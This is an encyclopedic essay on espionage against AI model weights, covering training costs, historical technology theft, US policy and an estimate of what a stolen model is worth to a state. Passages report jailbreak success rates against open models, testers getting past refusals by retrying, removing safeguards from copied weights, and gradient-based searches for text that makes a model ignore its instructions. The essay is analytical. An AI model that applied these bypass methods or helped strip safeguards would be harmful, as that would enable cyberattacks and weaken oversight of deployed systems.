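# AI model weights as a target of espionage

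## What model weights are and what it means to steal a model

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training. Anyone who copies them and has a description of the model's structure can run the system without having paid to train it. Governments and AI companies now expect that foreign states may try to steal the weights of the most capable systems, called frontier models, and much of the policy on security standards, export controls and staff vetting is based on that expectation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they noted other kinds of breach at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

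### Training and running a model

The models behind services such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the program multiplies the number passing along the connection by that weight. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers and passes them through all the layers to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. This process is called inference, or running the model, and it does not change the weights.

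Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random, so a new network produces nonsense. The developers feed it examples, such as a passage whose next word it has to predict, and measure the error in its prediction. An algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the size of the error and η is a step size that the developers choose. In the first stage, pre-training, the network goes through billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, the developers adjust the same weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct.

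Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate. The standard study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most expensive training run on record by July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

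Even these sums leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs also took a minority of spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, according to figures they disclosed when they went public. A 2024 study by Epoch AI put research salaries at 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, hardware at 47–67% and energy at only 2–6%.

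A thief who copies the finished weights gets the benefit of the failed experiments along with the final run, and repeats neither.

### What the file looks like

Weights are stored on disk as files of numbers that a person could not read as facts or rules. The size of the files is the number of parameters times the space each one takes up. Parameters are the weights plus some related learned numbers called biases, which RAND also counts as weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 4 trillion bytes, or 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive from an ordinary shop. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about nine hours. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and the owner may not notice because the originals stay in place.

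The number of bytes per parameter is partly the developer's choice. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights were released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the format needs some extra numbers for scaling. K3 has 40% more parameters than the model in the example but takes up less than half the space. Files this big are still awkward to smuggle out of a company's network, and RAND regards their size as helpful to defenders.

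A copied model needs chips to run, but far fewer than it took to train. Dell lists one of its servers, fitted with Nvidia's B300 chips, as compatible with K3. When Willison wrote about the release, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, already offered K3 from seven providers, most at Moonshot AI's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Companies that had spent nothing on training K3 could sell access to it as soon as they had the file.

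### Open-weight and closed-weight models

Moonshot AI lets anyone download that file for free, which makes K3 an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send questions and get answers through an app or an API, an interface that connects their own software to the model. Some developers of closed models also let customers adjust a model to their needs without giving them the weights.

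Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and the data, and many attach conditions. K3's licence, for example, requires businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits the company with never calling this open source.

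Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines, even if the website that hosted the weights takes them down. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen closed weights would carry the same risks, in the hands of someone without the legal and commercial worries that restrain a company.

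Spies have no reason to steal weights that anyone can download, so the likely targets are closed models, mainly those that can do something the best open models cannot. In July 2026, the gap between open and closed models was small on some tests. Moonshot AI reported a score of 67.5 for its open model K3 on the coding test DeepSWE, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 trailed Fable 5 by almost ten points without tools.

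### Four things a thief could want

"Stealing an AI model" can mean stealing the weights, the training methods, the designs of chips and data centres, or the answers the model gives.

Someone who has a model's weights can run the model at once, adapt it to new tasks and strip out its safeguards, without doing any research of their own. According to RAND, they need only two other things, the computing power for inference and the architecture, which is the plan of how many layers the network has and how they connect. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, since it determines the sizes of the tables of numbers that make them up. The weights do not give the thief the means to make the next model. They do not contain the training data in usable form, or any record of what the developers tried and abandoned. They also come without the software that turns a model into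 a product, such as the programs that let it search the web or carry out a long task in steps. The stolen copy becomes outdated when the developer trains a successor.

Training methods are the unpublished know-how for building models: algorithms, data recipes, code and experimental results. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights". It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, so a developer whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times the computing for the same result. A good method can also be reused from one model to the next, unlike a set of weights, which is one model. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning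 from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

A stolen method is of little direct use without chips, data and capable engineers, although its holder could sell it to someone better equipped. It is uncertain how much the method would save even a well-equipped rival. If a leading developer uses most of its computing to find out what works, a follower that already knows should be able to skip much of that research and use a larger share of its computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it and Z.ai does not, but they decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

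Methods also leak differently from weights. Nobody can memorise 4 terabytes of weights, but some of the most valuable ideas in the field take a few sentences to explain, so an engineer can memorise one or let it slip at a party. Other methods are large systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. Someone who examines stolen weights closely can also work out some of the methods behind them.

Chip designs and data-centre plans are further back in the chain. Chip designs show how to make the processors, and data-centre plans show how to connect, power and cool tens of thousands of them. Stealing them would help a state train and run any number of models over many years, but it would not supply a model or a recipe for one, and the state would still need factories to make the chips. Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, argued in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models that China cannot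 build more powerful models than the United States without US chips, because its own production capacity is limited. Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter chip controls, so this is an advocate's judgement. If it is right, a stolen chip design would help China less than a shipment of smuggled chips.

The model's answers are the only target that the owner routinely gives to customers. A customer who collects them in bulk can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. This takes less computing than training from scratch and requires no break-in, though it usually violates the terms of service. The imitator still needs its own model and the chips to train it, and can learn only what the collected answers reveal. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier but cannot close the gap completely.

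### Espionage, commercial theft and crime

An intelligence service's work includes collection and counterintelligence. Collection means gathering information about foreigners, whether from recruited sources, intercepted messages or hacked computers. US law, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2023), defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, which covers a private AI company abroad. Counterintelligence means protecting against other countries' spies. NIST's *counterintelligence*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, quotes a presidential order whose broader definition includes deceiving and exploiting those spies. An officer who finds a spy inside an AI company may therefore want to leave them in place for a while and feed them false material, while the company would rather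 dismiss them immediately.

Stealing model weights does not fit neatly into the usual idea of intelligence collection. An intelligence service that finds out how well a foreign model can break into computers has gathered intelligence in the ordinary sense. If it copies the weights, it also gains the model's ability to break into computers.

Commercial theft differs from espionage mainly in who is supposed to benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) compares the two offences in the US Economic Espionage Act. For theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, the thief must know that the act will injure the owner to someone else's benefit. For economic espionage, under section 1831, it is enough that the thief intends to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. An engineer who copies weights to a private drive could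 be guilty of either, depending on whom the copy is for. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, written for federal courts in California and other western states, includes unauthorised copying and downloading, so leaving the original in place is no defence.

The benefit to a foreign state need not be economic, so helping its army would count. It is less clear how involved the state must be. On this point, the jury instruction covers only what the defendant intended or knew, but an archived Justice Department manual entry for prosecutors, *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, describes "foreign government activity" as a requirement of section 1831.

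Ordinary criminals want money, from a ransom or a sale, and may not care who the buyer is, and that buyer can be a state. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) describes a large Chinese industry of private hacking contractors that steal data abroad to sell to the Chinese authorities. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and employees of i-Soon, an "ostensibly private" company. According to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, that ministry and the Ministry of State Security used a wide network of such companies to hide their own part in the hacking. In other cases prosecutors have accused state officers directly. The Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes a campaign to obtain intellectual property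 and confidential business information from companies and universities, and identifies three of the four defendants as officers of a provincial security department. These are allegations in indictments, and none of the accounts mentions model weights.

Cases are hardest to classify when a company takes a rival's technology for its own use and its government knows, approves or quietly helps. Anthropic makes such a claim when it writes that an authoritarian state backs the large distillation operations against US models. Investigators can look for evidence that a ministry gave orders or paid for the results, but a government that merely lets a company carry on may leave no trace. From outside, the case looks like commercial theft.

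## How the target moved from research secrets to trained models

States stole scientific research from one another long before there were trained models to copy. The state was clearly involved in the best-known Soviet cases, where intelligence officers ran the agents and government bodies decided what to collect. With a stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to do most of the work of building the machine.

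### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined its atomic weapons programme in 1941 and offered later that year to tell the Soviet Union about it. In 1943 Britain sent him to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He developed many of the designs and equations used there, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a history by the British security service MI5, and passed information to a Soviet courier in New York and Santa Fe. He kept spying after returning to Britain in 1946, until codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages about his meetings with the courier. A British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison in 1950.

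His most useful delivery came in June 1945. It consisted of a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States tested in New Mexico in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In this design, explosive charges compress a hollow sphere of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The Americans had put the full resources of their Los Alamos laboratory into the method and were not sure it would work until they tested it. Soviet scientists could start from a design they soon knew had worked.

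Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, at first feared that the intelligence material was a fabrication meant to mislead his scientists. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) quotes an account by the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, and a colleague, in which specialists needed extensive experiments and calculations to establish that the information was authentic. The Soviet Union also had no plutonium, and it had to build an entire industry to make plutonium and the enriched uranium for later bombs.

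Shamberg's description of one uranium plant in the Urals shows how much effort was involved. Seven thousand prisoners worked on the site, and for the first years the builders did nearly everything by hand because they had almost no machinery. The plant passed uranium gas through more than 6,000 connected units, each of which slightly raised the share of the isotope needed for a bomb. When the first units started up in 1948, they broke down and the gas decomposed, so the plant produced almost no highly enriched uranium. Lavrentii Beria, who answered to Stalin for the project, gave the engineers three months to fix the plant and told them to prepare for prison if they failed. They reached 75% enrichment, and another plant, with a 6,000-ton electromagnet, raised it to the 94% needed for the bomb. The uranium went into the second Soviet bomb, tested in 1951.

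Some of what the Soviet scientists needed was not in any document. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, uses the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people acquire only by doing the work, such as machining plutonium. The Soviet team had to develop these skills for themselves, and they took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Dennis also cites Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos but failed in its first two tests. Livermore was trying new designs and materials, though, so its failures are weaker evidence that copying a working design is hard.

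Shamberg estimates that the American design saved about a year, and Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* puts the effect of Fuchs's spying at a year or two. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed much more and presented themselves as the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Khariton had his own reputation to defend, but he had also admitted in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one, a fact he could have kept denying.

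### The Farewell dossier

In 1970 the Soviet leadership turned technical espionage into a large standing programme. The KGB set up a unit called Directorate T, whose officers abroad, known as Line X, collected Western technology. Two government bodies, one for science and one for the arms industry, listed what to get. Weiss describes the programme in *The Farewell Dossier* from the point of view of an American official who worked against it. Line X put its own people into Soviet trade and science delegations. On a visit to Boeing, one guest had put adhesive on his shoes so that metal samples would stick to them. Another time, the heads of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which was legal and left the Defense Department no time to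 object.

Export controls gave Line X more work. In 1974 President Nixon banned sales of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss writes that the Soviet Union then had to design its own computers and use espionage to fill the gaps.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material Line X collected. French intelligence gave him the code name Farewell. He photographed 4,000 documents, which France shared with the United States in 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that the unit had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. This figure probably comes from Directorate T's own reports, and the directorate had good reason to look successful. Weiss nevertheless concluded from the documents that Soviet military and civil research relied largely on Western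 work.

The theft did not close the technology gap with the West. By Weiss's account, Soviet computers and microelectronics were more than a decade behind Western ones when the programme started, and Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser later put the gap at 15 years. Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products, their plants were badly organised and quality control was poor. Line X also missed some important items, including the designs for a supercomputer. An engineer with a stolen chip could see what Western factories could make but still had no factory that could make it. By the time a copy was ready, Western firms had moved on to newer ones.

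Stolen goods could also be sabotaged. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the head of the CIA that the United States supply Line X with some of the products on its list, altered so that they would pass as genuine at first but fail later. He writes that faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Weiss was describing the success of his own idea, so these claims deserve some caution. He also argued that the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviet Union would then have to suspect everything Line X collected.

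### AI research in the open

AI developers had few research secrets while they published their methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the number of parameters, the sources of the training text and the amount of computing used. A foreign laboratory could read all this on the day it came out. Its engineers still needed chips, data and much tacit knowledge, so a government that wanted to help them had more reason to target people, chip designs and source code than research results.

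People take tacit knowledge with them when they move. In February 2025 a US Senate committee held a hearing, published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), on Chinese efforts to obtain research from the Energy Department's laboratories, which work on AI as well as nuclear weapons. The committee's chairman, Mike Lee, said China had used the Thousand Talents Program, a state recruitment scheme, to attract Chinese scientists home after they had built careers in American laboratories. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the department, said that when he took office its rules allowed researchers to work for China and a US national laboratory at the same time.

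Much of this is not legally theft. Anna Puglisi, a former senior US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified that China collects technology through scientists, business people and students, whereas American defences focus on intelligence officers, military uses and illegal acts. Researchers who change employers take what they have learned with them. The committee's senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, warned of the harm in shutting such people out, since international students earn 60% of US doctorates in computer science.

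Chips were already on Line X's list, and they became more important to AI as developers trained larger models. Dabbar accused China of appropriating technologies including semiconductors and GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, but he cited no particular case in his opening statement.

Source code is the third thing that publication left out, at least in part, because a company can publish a method and keep the software that runs it secret. The programs that nuclear weapons designers use to simulate explosions are a similar asset. By the 1990s, a modern American one could run to a million lines, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi. The designers they interviewed stressed that the programs did not replace human judgement, so even a thief with the complete code would have lacked that judgement.

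### The end of open publication

Training then became so expensive that few organisations could afford to repeat it, and leading companies stopped explaining how they trained their models.

The second change is usually dated to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023. It states that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback, all published techniques. It contains "no further details" about the model's size, the hardware, the computing used, the data or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons and did not mention espionage. It planned to give more information to selected outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

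Researchers outside OpenAI had to guess at GPT-4's size. That same month, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated it from a graph in OpenAI's report and from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training data. OpenAI's earlier formulas gave an estimate of about 17 trillion parameters, trained on some 60 times as much text as had been available for GPT-3. Figures that Google had published for a model with a different structure gave about 1.1 trillion parameters and much less text, which the paper describes as more realistic. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 15, and both rely on numbers that companies published when they were more open.

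OpenAI began withholding its weights before it stopped publishing its methods. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers, but the GPT-3 paper gave extensive technical detail, so a well-funded rival could have trained something similar without stealing anything. That became harder with GPT-4, because OpenAI no longer published its methods and a single training run now cost tens of millions of dollars.

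Within a few years, training became expensive and companies grew secretive about their methods. The higher training costs made weights more valuable to steal. Secrecy did the same for the methods, which nobody needs to steal while they are in print. If companies had kept publishing as training costs rose, spies would still have had a reason to go after weights, but much less reason to go after research.

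Stealing weights saves a thief more work than stealing the older targets did. Fuchs's papers saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but its programme still took four years. A thief with a complete set of weights can skip all of the training. Dennis describes a milder version of this in biology. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that anyone could buy. A trained model likewise lets other people use the results of its developers' skill without having that skill themselves.

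Stolen weights are also easier to check than stolen designs. Soviet physicists needed months of experiments to tell whether Fuchs's design was genuine, whereas a thief can load stolen weights and see how well the model answers. The thief might still miss a fault planted by the owner, as Line X missed planted faults if Weiss's account is right.

### Weights in US policy

Two documents signed by President Biden brought weights into American security policy. The earlier one was the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 30 October 2023. It defined a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk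 to security, for example by helping people without expertise make biological weapons. The companies had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them.

Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Models with safeguards were still covered. Companies only had to report, so one with weak protection would have complied by describing that protection accurately.

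President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

The other Biden document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dates from 24 October 2024, some months after RAND's study of how to protect weights. The 2023 order had dealt with weights mainly as part of the risk from dangerous models. The memorandum added the risk of losing a national advantage and included a section on foreign intelligence threats. It said that foreign governments "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own security, and listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods they had used before.

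The memorandum also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities". Under current methods, according to the memorandum, these include "the model weights of a trained AI system" and, in some cases, the training data and code. The definition could also cover other information that might be critical in future kinds of AI.

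The memorandum gave White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better identify foreign threats to American AI. The Office had 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The memorandum also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to critical technical artifacts. None of this required an AI company to protect its weights. Trump replaced the memorandum with a new one, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

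The Trump administration's strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), is less specific about what to guard. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes passages calling on the government to address risks to "American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems" and to help companies "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. The term "AI innovations" would cover weights, but also an unpublished training method or a chip design.

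The plan also calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. It remains the administration's stated policy but has never had legal force. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

### An addition to the older targets

Spies have always stolen finished products as well as research when they could. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union copied an American bomber, the B-29, and a Rolls-Royce jet engine. Line X later collected thousands of samples along with its documents. Model weights differ from these earlier targets because a thief can duplicate them without a factory.

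Officials also remain concerned about the older targets. The sentence in the 2024 memorandum that told investment reviewers to watch for critical technical artifacts also listed training techniques, improvements to algorithms and advances in hardware. At the Senate hearing four months later, Lee and Dabbar spoke in their opening statements about scientists, laboratory visits and stolen inventions. In 2026, RAND followed its study of weights with a report on protecting methods.

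People who want stricter security at AI companies usually name several targets at once. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on the Action Plan, warns that the companies cannot yet protect their "model weights and algorithmic secrets" from China. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and proposes that the government classify high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The history of the bomb only partly supports this comparison. Nuclear secrecy protected designs that took years of industrial work to use, and that delay gave other governments time to notice and respond. Someone who steals a model and already has the chips to run it could use it within days, so security has to prevent the theft.

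Arnold also writes that Chinese intelligence services probably already have access to weights and model architectures, citing a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy with unusual access to the industry. No public case confirms this for weights. The policy documents don't confirm it either, because they record what American officials decided to guard, and officials could have made that decision based solely on the value of weights. The 2024 memorandum's judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" want American AI is about innovation in general. If the government had evidence at the time that a foreign service was seeking weights in particular, it left that evidence out of the public text.

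## What a stolen model is worth to a state

The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could have got without stealing. Stealing a leading closed model saves a state hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, but the state can also download a model that is only some months less advanced for free. Theft therefore mainly gives it the use of a better model during those months.

### What the thief gains

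A large state that steals a model may value the computing power it saves on training more than the money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory that obtained a finished American model could use its scarce chips to run that model, or to experiment on the next one, instead of training one itself.

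A state with its own copy can also use the model in ways the developer would forbid, because it can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot ban it. The state gains privacy as well, since the developer cannot see what it asks the stolen copy. An intelligence officer who asks an American company's own deployment of the model about the control software of a foreign power station shows the company what the agency is interested in.

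Much of this freedom already comes with open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The study comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also got past refusals by an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got round this by trying again a few times.

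*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which observed hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. The groups then more than doubled the number of their attacks. For these groups, a model would be worth stealing only if it did this work much better than the free ones.

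A state that has the weights can also train the model further on material it would never send to a foreign company, such as intercepted messages, records of its own hacking operations or manuals for its weapons. This takes far less computing than the original training. When a developer adapts a closed model for a customer, it can see the data and refuse the job.

Someone with the weights can also study the model for weaknesses. They can use the mathematics that adjusts the weights during training to calculate how a small change in the input would affect the answer, which helps them search for text that makes the model ignore its instructions or overlook an attack. The attacker can make millions of attempts on private machines, where the developer cannot see them. This is most useful if the victim's government or companies rely on the same model, for example to screen email or look for flaws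 in software.

A model that finds software vulnerabilities is valuable to both attackers and defenders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A state with a stolen copy could have searched the same software and exploited the vulnerabilities before anyone fixed them.

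Finally, a state can use a stolen model to help build a new one. The stolen model can write and check training examples. The state can also see the probability it gave to every possible word at each point in an answer, and training a new model on these probabilities works better than training it on answers bought from the developer. If the stolen model is good enough at programming and research, it can also do some of the engineers' work.

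### Chips, staff and ageing

A shortage of chips limits some uses of a stolen model more than others. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A state that hoped to spread a stolen model through its economy would have the same difficulty, and would also have to hide where the model came from.

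Espionage takes much less computing. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A full-length attempt by one of two Claude models cost about $85 at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, ten thousand attempts would cost $850,000, which many intelligence services could afford.

The thief also needs engineers who can write software to run the model across many chips, connect it to tools, and find out why it gives worse answers than the original. They should also check it for faults the owner may have planted. A state with its own AI industry has such people, though it may have to take them off other projects and tell them about the theft.

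A stolen copy also ages quickly, because the thief gets no updates. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares open and closed models on an index of test scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in June 2026, and Fable 5.1 scored 337 in September. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368. A thief who took Fable 5 in June would have been two versions behind by the end of the year, and would have had to break in again to catch up.

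### Counting the months gained

A simple formula puts these gains and limits on one scale:

months gained = *G* − *D*

*G* is the number of months until the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing. *D* is the number of months the thief needs to put the stolen model to use. If *D* is as large as *G*, the thief gains no time, because an equally good model is free to download by the time the copy is running.

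For general ability, *G* is currently about three months. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a public closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months from January to late May 2026.

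These figures measure how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached. A thief cares about how long open models will take to match the stolen one. These two lengths of time are equal only if the gap stays constant, which can be checked using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Someone who copied Fable 5 on the day it reached its score in June would have had a model better than any open model for at most 148 days, until K3.1 Pro overtook it. For Fable 5.1, the equivalent period was 64 days.

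The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, then the best open model in this field, with earlier closed ones. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure came from long simulated attacks, which AISI considered weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a similar gap, since K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November and the closed model it matched dates from June.

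All these numbers depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, public scores overstate open models' abilities, and a stolen model is worth several more months of progress than those scores indicate.

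*D* is harder to estimate because there is no public case of a state using stolen weights. A service with chips and software ready might need days, while one that first has to buy chips and hire engineers could need most of a year. The table uses one month for a well-prepared thief and four for a slower one. The last two rows are for a model six months ahead of anything its developer or a competitor has released.

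| Stolen model | Gap *G* | Months gained if *D* = 1 | Months gained if *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public closed model, general use | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Best public closed model, hacking | 6–7 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Unreleased model, general use | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Unreleased model, hacking | 12–13 | 11–12 | 8–9 |

On these figures, a slow thief who steals a public model for general use gains nothing. Stealing the same model for hacking makes more sense, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in a war or a crisis. But the open-weight models that a state could use for free are already dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, summarised in its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six versions.

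*G* and *D* also differ between states. Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in November, so the Chinese government could have had the model before foreigners could download it. The government may also have access to models that Chinese companies have not released. That makes *G* smaller for China than for a state like North Korea, which probably has fewer chips and a longer *D*.

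### Unreleased models

Developers have a new model for some time before they sell it, if they sell it at all. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models, but outsiders rarely know how much earlier, so the six months in the table are an assumption.

Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough check, because Anthropic announced it without releasing it to the public. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with comparable hacking abilities had arrived, including GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and took a month to set it up would have had about four months to use it before then. A theft during development would have given the thief more time.

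An unreleased model is more valuable to steal for other reasons too. Nobody can buy access to it, so a rival cannot collect its answers and imitate them. Outside defenders have not had a chance to learn what it can do and prepare. It may also lack the safeguards that a developer adds before release.

The largest gain would come from a model that speeds up AI research. The formula counts a stolen model's value only until something equally good becomes available, but research leaves lasting results. If a stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's research for eight months, and no model available elsewhere could do the same, the thief would get sixteen months of research done in eight and keep the extra eight months of progress after the model was out of date.

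Doubling the speed of research would take a lot of computing power for experiments as well as a capable model. A state that stole a model but was short of chips could have thousands of copies of an artificial researcher proposing experiments and too few machines to run them.

### Weights or training methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that protecting training methods was more urgent than protecting model weights. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the future of AI, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would not do much for China. He was more concerned about the methods laboratories were then developing for the first model to match human abilities in general, which he thought possible by 2027.

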